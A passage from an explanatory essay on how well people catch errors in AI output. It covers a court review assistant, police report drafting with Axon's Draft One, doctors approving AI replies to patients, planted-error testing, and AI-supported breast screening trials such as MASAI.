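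The aided students caught more defects, 84% compared with 75%. The assistant reduced the total number of mistakes by 76, but 68 of those were false alarms.

Accuracy on a single requirement can mislead in the same way. With the assistant, students made about half as many mistakes on the debtor's address but caught one fewer defect. Accuracy hardly changed on whether the request matched the complaint, but the catch rate rose from 61% to 94%, with about five more false alarms. Worledge and colleagues describe this rise in the catch rate as a difference of one or two cases, although their rates imply six reviews. Unaided students caught eight of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and aided students caught nine. These numbers are too small to establish how much the assistant helps with the defects that matter most to defendants.

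The court may also not need fewer false alarms. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Unlike the court, which rejects too few requests, the students tended to reject too many, so a tool that made them less suspicious might affect court staff differently. Worledge and colleagues note that because the students rejected requests readily without the tool, the results may understate how much it would help the court catch defects.

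The assistant may not save the court's attorneys time either. By a rough calculation, it cut the students' time from 5.8 to 4.3 minutes per case, which is still slightly longer than the attorneys take now.

In her newspaper column *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026), a California judge reports only the trial's average accuracy and speed. She warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge. The court therefore needs to know what reviewers do when the assistant is wrong.

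### When the assistant was wrong

The trial gives only a partial answer. For each requirement, Worledge and colleagues plot how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations aided students corrected, next to how many of the same items unaided students got right. They conclude that aided students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on it too much in a few cases per requirement.

They don't give an overall accuracy rate for these items or test the difference statistically. They also don't separate defects the assistant missed from sound items it flagged, although a missed defect can cost a defendant part of their wages, while a false flag mostly wastes time. They don't report what share of the real defects the assistant flagged, which is c in the formula from the first section.

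The overall average doesn't show whether aided students did worse on the items the assistant got wrong, which were about 7% of the total. If they had scored 20 points lower than unaided students on those items, their overall accuracy would have dropped by only 1.5 points, and a small gain on the other items would have hidden that drop.

### Making the AI err on purpose

Researchers can get more evidence about wrong advice by inserting it themselves. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, using a task based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. They analysed results from 450 people in Germany, who each looked through 12 social media posts, two of them illegal. For an illegal post, the person had to choose the German legal provision it violated.

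One group worked unaided. A second saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no recommendation, which the team calls "evaluative" help. For both AI groups, the help was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the evaluative help was wrong, it gave stronger supporting arguments for an incorrect provision than for the others.

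When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with evaluative help chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, 82.0% of people with evaluative help chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. People also took longer with evaluative help. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

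If these rates are accurate, a single suggestion gives better average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The court's assistant was right about 93% of the time. If the court's reviewers responded similarly, a court comparing the two designs by average accuracy would choose the single suggestion, even though it would leave reviewers more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Among the AI's errors, near misses did the most damage, such as suggesting public incitement to crime for a post that was incitement to hatred. Evaluative help had a large advantage on these errors. People were much better at rejecting irrelevant suggestions, such as a privacy offence, even when they saw only that one suggestion. Sekwenz and colleagues report an advantage for evaluative help on every type of error, but their statistical model implies little or none on irrelevant suggestions.

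The experiment doesn't show that evaluative help is better than no help, because the published accuracy comparisons cover only the two AI groups. In the DeepMind study, the AI debate didn't clearly improve on unaided work. Arguments on both sides may therefore be useful mainly because they avoid the harm a single answer can do. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, since the team excluded people who reported harmless posts.

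Better choices of provision didn't lead to better reports in other respects. Trained raters found people's written reasons no better with either form of AI help than without it. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of people with evaluative help chose a severe sanction such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those with a single suggestion. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that people who classified the posts better also chose more proportionate sanctions.

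### Noticing an error and acting on it

The teaching-video study, *EduPanel*, measured whether experts detected the AI's errors separately from how they decided on their own ratings. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could change their own ratings. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the 26 planted errors.

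The 44% catch rate is the share of planted errors for which the expert marked agreement as 1 or 2. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points away from the AI's real score and 55% of those that were four points away, so a single catch rate depends partly on how obvious the researchers made the errors.

The experts were reluctant to change their own ratings, but they had made them before seeing the AI's, so an expert who noticed a planted error could often respond correctly by changing nothing. Only 17% of the revisions that followed a planted error, about 11 revisions across 312 ratings, moved towards the wrong score. The experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but few of those errors made a final rating worse.

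A court reviewer who sees the assistant's verdict before making a decision has no earlier answer of her own to fall back on. If she doubts a "Satisfied" but lets it stand, the debt buyer may still get its judgment even though she noticed the problem. A test that measured only her agreement with the assistant would count this as a catch, while one that looked only at her decision would count it as a miss and wouldn't show whether she had overlooked the defect or been reluctant to object. Better highlighting might help reviewers who overlook defects, but probably not those who are reluctant to object.

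The teaching-video results are only a rough guide to other work. The study had no group that rated the videos a second time without the AI, so it can't show how much the experts' earlier ratings protected them. A single researcher decided the correct ratings after seeing the AI's comments. The study also included only planted errors that experts could verify from the video, which probably made those errors easier to catch. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this in their first ratings, but the AI flagged it.

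### What to report before granting access

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. To support a decision on access, the study should report how many defects reviewers catch when the assistant flags them and when it misses them, and compare both figures with unaided reviews of the same files. It should do the same for false alarms, and break the results down by legal requirement and defect severity. It should also record whether the reviewer noticed each defect and whether the court then refused, reduced or returned the claim.

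The team also replaced defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders, and the assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. That test covered only the assistant, so the court would still need to check the decisions of the people who use it.

Results this detailed require far more files. If, for illustration, the assistant missed one defect in five, the court would need about 1,150 files to collect 100 missed defects at the trial's rate of 89 defects in 204 reviews. Having three people check each file, as in the trial, would take about 800 hours in total.

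Planting errors in copies of real files would be cheaper, although the low-prevalence effect could make the catch rate look too high. Planted errors would also cover defects that the trial didn't include. None of the files in the comparison lacked a valid sworn declaration, so the trial can't show whether a reviewer would notice a missing one when the assistant marked that requirement "Satisfied".

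## Police reports and patient messages: does the person who signs catch the errors?

The Los Angeles court took part in a trial of its assistant before relying on it for real cases. Many police departments and health systems have put drafting tools into daily use without comparable tests, and count on the officer or doctor who signs the text to catch its mistakes. More than 100 health systems use AI to help answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

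### How an officer checks a Draft One report

Draft One is software from Axon, the leading supplier of police body cameras in the US. It transcribes a recording's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person police report. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-4. The software doesn't analyse the video, so the report leaves out what the officer saw unless somebody said it aloud or the officer adds it.

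According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can request a draft report five minutes after the recording stops. She selects the recording, enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and chooses a length. She can also dictate or type more details for the software to add to the draft. She then corrects the text, with the recording and transcript on the same screen, and fills in bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. Before she submits the report or copies it into another system, she types her name under a statement that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events".

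Each police department can also require, or only recommend, a minimum amount of editing. It can have the software insert "obvious errors" after the officer accepts the draft. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels. The software won't release the report until the officer has removed them all.

The squirrels test whether the officer read the text, but she can reject them without looking at the recording or thinking about what happened. The setting also doesn't measure what share of the errors officers catch, because every officer eventually has to remove them all. A more informative version would insert a plausible mistake, such as the wrong street, and record whether the officer had corrected it when she first tried to submit the report. The editing requirement is an even weaker check, because she can meet it by rewording correct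 sentences.

Officers can sometimes bypass the safeguards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers do this at least three times. Even without the bug, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software requires a signature.

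### Why the first draft matters

When EFF investigated, Draft One didn't keep the original draft. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a department used another company's records system, the draft existed only in the officer's browser and disappeared when she closed the tab. The logs recorded that she had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what she had changed.

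Without the draft, nobody can work out a catch rate afterwards. Suppose two officers each submit a report with one error. The first officer's draft had ten errors and she removed nine, while the second officer's draft had one and he missed it. Their catch rates are 90% and zero, but a supervisor who compares the final reports with the recordings finds one error in each. Running the software again wouldn't reliably recover the draft, because the model might write something different and Axon doesn't store the details the officer dictated or typed.

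Axon had better access to this information than its customers did. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes an "edit analysis" in which a language model compares the AI draft with the submitted report and Axon keeps a summary of the changes. Police departments can opt out. These summaries could show what officers tend to correct, but to calculate a catch rate, someone would also have to check the submitted reports against the recordings for errors the officers left in.

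The product's March 2026 user guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so at least some departments can now keep the original draft. According to the same guide, when officers work in Axon's evidence system, their edits still exist only in the browser tab.

### Who refused the tool, and whether it saves time

In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that they wouldn't accept report narratives written with AI help. They were the first prosecutors in the country to publicly announce such a refusal, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). In their memo, which GeekWire obtained, they described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. A spokesperson also said that the office wanted its cases to hold up in court, according to FOX 13 Seattle's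 *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*.

One bad report doesn't show how often officers miss errors, and officers also make mistakes when they write every word themselves. But the prosecutors had little other evidence. Fair and Just Prosecution, a group that works with elected prosecutors, notes that without published test results even the police can't judge how well the tool works. The prosecutors presented the refusal as temporary and said they hoped the technology would become reliable. They don't control which software the police buy, but their refusal made this tool largely useless for criminal cases in the county.

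The evidence that Draft One saves time is mixed. In a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized police department, Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance had no significant effect on how long reports took. Techdirt describes a department where most officers believed the tool made them faster, but the data showed it did not. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, the first to test Draft One, stopped using it in 2024. So did police in Anchorage, Alaska, who said it saved no time. Some other departments report saving time, though EFF notes that their results vary from officer to officer.

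Time saved is an ambiguous measure for a tool like this, because an officer saves the most by signing without reading and may save nothing if they compare each sentence with the recording.

### What California and Utah require

California's governor approved SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, on 10 October 2025. Police agencies must disclose the use of AI in a report, keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and identify the officer and the footage used, according to a press release from the California Senate. *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, adds that the software must record who edited the report and that an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. Agencies had until 1 January 2026 to adopt a policy.

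With the AI's draft, the final report and the recording, an agency can now calculate how many of the AI's errors its officers correct, but only if it keeps the draft the officer edited. An officer using Draft One can ask for a shorter or longer version, or add details and generate the text again. If she edits the third version, the catch rate has to be measured from that version, and an agency that kept only the first still couldn't calculate it. California's Penal Code section 13663 defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", while LCW reads the law as covering all drafts.

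Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. It requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI, and any report written partly or wholly with generative AI must carry a disclaimer and the author's certification that the report is accurate. The main provisions in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) don't include a requirement to keep the AI draft. The legislature's *S.B. 205*, introduced in January 2026, proposed extending the rules to other kinds of AI.

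Disclosure makes the reports easier to find. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a notice in each report, used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. But a researcher who has the list but not the AI drafts can count only the errors that officers left in the final reports.

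### Doctors who approve replies to patients

Researchers can avoid the missing-draft problem by putting known errors into the drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit them before sending. Four drafts contained errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child mistaken for a stomach bug.

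The 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of them must have edited the draft but left the error in. Their edits could have met a minimum-editing rule like the one in Draft One.

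The simulation shows a low catch rate, but it doesn't show that the AI caused it. No comparison group answered the same messages without drafts, and some doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway. The published summaries also don't give a false alarm rate. Errors were common in the simulation, at four drafts in 18. If errors are rarer in ordinary work, the low-prevalence effect could lead doctors to catch an even smaller share of them. But a doctor who knows the patient and is responsible for the outcome might read more carefully than a volunteer in a simulation.

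At work, doctors also ignore most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies. In three pilots in live medical record systems, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, doctors judged that about 7% of the AI's drafts risked severe harm or death. Ignoring most drafts limits this harm, but how much depends on whether doctors discard the faulty drafts or just the badly written ones.

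The effects on time resemble those in policing. Hu and colleagues describe one pilot in which reading and writing times didn't change, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. In another, doctors spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth researchers later analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors in AI drafts can add to doctors' work.

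### Giving doctors wrong advice on purpose

A randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cited, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested more directly how wrong AI output affects doctors' judgement. In Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

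Physicians with the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the difference was 14.0 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the cases with wrong advice was about 37 points. Some of this difference comes from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations. A third group with no AI would separate the two effects. The trial therefore shows that physicians did much worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but not how far they fell below their unaided level.

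A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

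The gain is useful but imprecise, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. The traffic light is also a second checking aid. Three other models may spot deliberate mistakes more easily than correlated errors, and in a hospital a green light could make a doctor more confident in a correlated error.

### Planted errors as a running test

All of these studies measured how well volunteers checked, and did so only once. An organisation that has given its own staff a tool needs to know whether they are still catching errors six months later. Airport security has used a method for this, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years.

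While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. The screener should respond as she would to a real threat, usually by pressing a button. If she does, the software shows a message that the threat was fictional and removes it so that she can examine the actual bag. If she lets the bag through, the software shows a message that she missed a fictional threat.

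The software records each hit and miss along with the type of weapon. Managers can combine months of results to see which weapons people overlook and who needs training. The test measures false alarms less well. When a screener stops a bag without a projected threat, she may have seen something real, and somebody has to search the bag to find out.

The same design would work for the nurse who approves AI-drafted replies. The software would occasionally change a correct dose in a draft to a wrong one and record whether she corrected it before pressing "send". It would then show her the planted error and restore the right dose. The score should depend on what she did with the message, because people sometimes notice an error without acting on it. To measure her false alarm rate, the software would also include unaltered drafts that a second person has checked.

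Immediate feedback shows the nurse what she missed and reminds her that errors occur, so her catch rate includes the effect of the reminders. If the clinic later stops the test to save money, her performance may fall, and the clinic will no longer be measuring it. To measure only how she works without reminders, the clinic would have to withhold the feedback, but it would still need to remove the planted errors.

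Planted errors are also misleading if people can tell they are planted. A gun that the software has pasted into an X-ray image of a bag may have unnatural edges, and a screener who has seen the same gun several times may remember it. In text, a planted sentence may differ in style from the rest of the draft. Staff can then become good at finding planted errors while still missing real ones. The best source of realistic errors to plant is the AI's past mistakes, which an organisation can collect only if it keeps the drafts.

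The number of planted errors also matters. If one draft in 100 has a real error and the clinic plants an error in one of every 20, the nurse encounters errors about six times as often as before. She will probably look harder, which is good for patients as long as the test continues. But people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so her score may overstate how many she would catch without the test.

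Finally, the organisation has to remove every planted error before it can do harm. An airport can do this easily because the fictional gun exists only on the screen. A planted wrong dose could harm a patient if the message were sent, so the software must hold each test message until it has restored the original. In a police report, a planted error would be a false statement in a legal document. If an agency keeps the draft, it also has to label the planted error, or a defence lawyer could later mistake it for an error by the AI or the officer. Testing officers on copies of closed cases would be safer, though they might realise they were being tested.

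### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the clinic's nurses used to catch 80% of errors and the manager wants to know whether an update to the tool has reduced this to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of errors she needs in each period:

errors per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after the update. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would give a false positive 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real fall from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

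If the manager relied on natural errors instead, somebody would have to re-check every item in full to find them. When one item in 100 contains an error, finding 290 errors means re-checking about 29,000 items in each period.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per period | Items to re-check per period with natural errors at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 | About 8,000 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 | About 29,000 |
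| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 | About 109,000 |

Re-checking 29,000 items at ten minutes each would take more than 4,800 hours. Collecting that many for a single period would take more than three years at the rate Palm Beach County produced Draft One reports.

If the clinic uses planted errors, the length of the test depends on how many it is willing to insert. A clinic that handles 1,000 drafts a week and plants an error in one of every 100 needs 29 weeks to reach 290 planted errors in each period. Planting one in every 20 shortens this to about six weeks, but the nurses then see errors much more often than usual. If their catch rate has fallen to 70%, they will miss about 87 of the 290, and the software has to stop every one of those from being sent.

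These numbers are minimums because the formula treats each planted error as an independent test. If a clinic divided 290 planted errors among five nurses, each would get 58, and a tired nurse may miss several in a row. Repeating the same few kinds of error also makes the tests less independent. The clinic would therefore need more than 290 to be as confident as the formula suggests, and far more to compare nurses. Airport screeners see enough bags for a manager to build up a record for each person, but a small clinic could probably detect only a large fall in the share of errors the whole team catches.

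## Breast screening: replacing a human reader with AI

Breast screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of women, and many of the cancers they miss are found within a couple of years. They can therefore detect smaller changes in the catch rate than a small clinic can, which makes it possible to test what happens when AI takes over part of the checking.

European guidelines call for double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. If the two disagree, a third reader or a meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading finds more small cancers than single reading, but it doubles the work of reading the images, most of which show no cancer. Programmes are also short of radiologists, according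 to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025).

AI can reduce this work by giving each examination a risk score, so that two radiologists read only the examinations with the highest scores and one reads the rest. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. The same decision therefore gives radiologists an aid and removes the second reader from the lower-scoring examinations, so the benefit of a good aid could hide the harm from losing that reader.

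### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American radiologists had already widely adopted an older kind of marking software, computer-aided detection (CAD). The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. These figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), which puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

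The first large comparison of mammogram reading with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) used 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD. After they did, their false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. With CAD, radiologists recalled 31 more women and found 0.05 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

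That study covered the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it and worked with film. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to find the tumours the radiologists had missed. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and their false alarm rates were 8.4% and 8.6%. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

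Of these radiologists, 107 had worked both with and without CAD. Comparing their own readings removes differences in skill between users and non-users. They caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. In the adjusted analysis, their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They may have overlooked cancers that the software left unmarked. But nobody assigned CAD at random. Half of these radiologists used it for at least 93% of their readings, and some read without it only because they also worked at a site that didn't have it, where the patients may have differed. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, which is less certain than their main finding that CAD brought no benefit.

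False marks help explain why CAD disappointed. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and she would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. The studies behind the approval had measured whether the software could mark cancers, not whether radiologists would find more of them with its help. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, published when CAD had been on the market for 17 years, Fenton (2015) asked Congress to end the payments. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice.

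In England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) had meanwhile tested CAD as a replacement for the second reader. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rates were 3.4% and 3.9%. If two readers find more cancers than one reader alone, this result implies that CAD helped the single reader, but the American data don't show this benefit. Radiologists may use the marks more carefully in a trial than in routine work. The American comparisons also weren't randomised, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

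### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested newer software in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas.

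AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44%. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 examinations, so the AI group needed about 111. By this rough calculation, about 11 in every 100 women in the AI group had two readers and the rest had one.

The researchers checked safety partway through the trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. These results were good enough for the trial to continue, but they didn't show how many cancers screening had missed in each group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,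 a position paper by an expert panel.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

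The number of cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to treatment the woman didn't need. Finding many such tumours raises a reader's detection rate without preventing any harm. Interval cancers are usually found because they cause symptoms, so a fall in their number is better evidence that screening found cancers that would have caused harm.

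In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers wouldn't have appeared as interval cancers. They may have been tumours that the next screening would have caught or that would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the catch rate, because the catch rate is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Its rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit to patients if many of the extra cancers were harmless.

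Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of missed disease. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In the rest, the tumour had either grown since the screening or been invisible to a human reader.

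### What non-inferiority means

A programme that adopts AI to save work doesn't need to show that it finds more cancers. It needs to show that it doesn't miss many more. A non-inferiority trial tests this by fixing in advance how much worse the new arrangement may be. In MASAI, the margin was 20%:

non-inferior if the upper confidence limit of (interval cancer rate with AI ÷ rate with double reading) is below 1.20

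The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin corresponds to a rate of about 2.11 per 1,000, which is 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the AI-supported arrangement passed.

This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference. With a tenth as many women and the same rates, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.34 to 2.3. The difference still wouldn't have been significant, but AI could have more than doubled the number of interval cancers. A small pilot that finds no significant difference may therefore provide very little evidence about safety.

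The result is also weaker than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer interval cancers beyond the smallest size category (38 versus 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

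The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 15%. If the Swiss proportions applied in Sweden, a radiologist could have caught only about a third of interval cancers. A 20% rise in all interval cancers would then mean a rise of about 64% in these visible ones, assuming that the number of invisible ones stayed the same. A margin that sounds cautious can therefore allow a large decline in the readers' performance. Software can sometimes pick up signs that people don't see, so AI might reduce the number of invisible interval cancers, but that benefit would partly hide any such decline.

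The same kind of test would suit other changes in AI access that are meant to save labour. A court could decide in advance how many extra defects it would tolerate in return for faster reviews, then randomly assign files to the old and new arrangements. It should set that limit for the errors that matter most rather than for overall accuracy. The main obstacle is sample size, since MASAI's result depended on only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

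### What radiologists do when the software is wrong

MASAI compared two whole screening arrangements and wasn't designed to show how radiologists respond to a wrong score. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

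| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean unnecessary tests. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how much less accurate the wrong suggestions made radiologists than they would have been alone. Two neighbouring categories can also lead to the same decision about recall, so choosing the wrong category doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

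Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the UK's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%. But their false alarm rate also fell, from 79% to 61%, on the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, so they evidently didn't just copy the software.

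A missing mark may reassure people more than a wrong mark alarms them. Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower both rates without any influence from the AI. Randomising the order of the rounds would have helped to separate these explanations. Eye tracking gives some support to the first, because readers looked at fewer points per second on the cancers that the software had missed, although the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

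In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI support. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that the software helped them devote more attention to suspicious areas. This helps when the software marks the right area, but it could leave less attention for a tumour elsewhere.

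Radiologists can also be more sceptical of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave second readers the marks of either a human or an AI first reader. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, second readers were about twice as likely to correct an error if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1%, against 13.6%). However, they mostly used this extra scrutiny to reject the AI's false alarms, and the final catch rate was still lower when the AI read first (85.2%, against 90.7%). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

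### Why the trial could succeed anyway

The experiments had a far higher proportion of wrong outputs than a screening programme would. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. Taib and colleagues chose 60 cases, and the software was wrong on 28 of them. In practice, the harm from wrong outputs depends on how many cancers the software misses.

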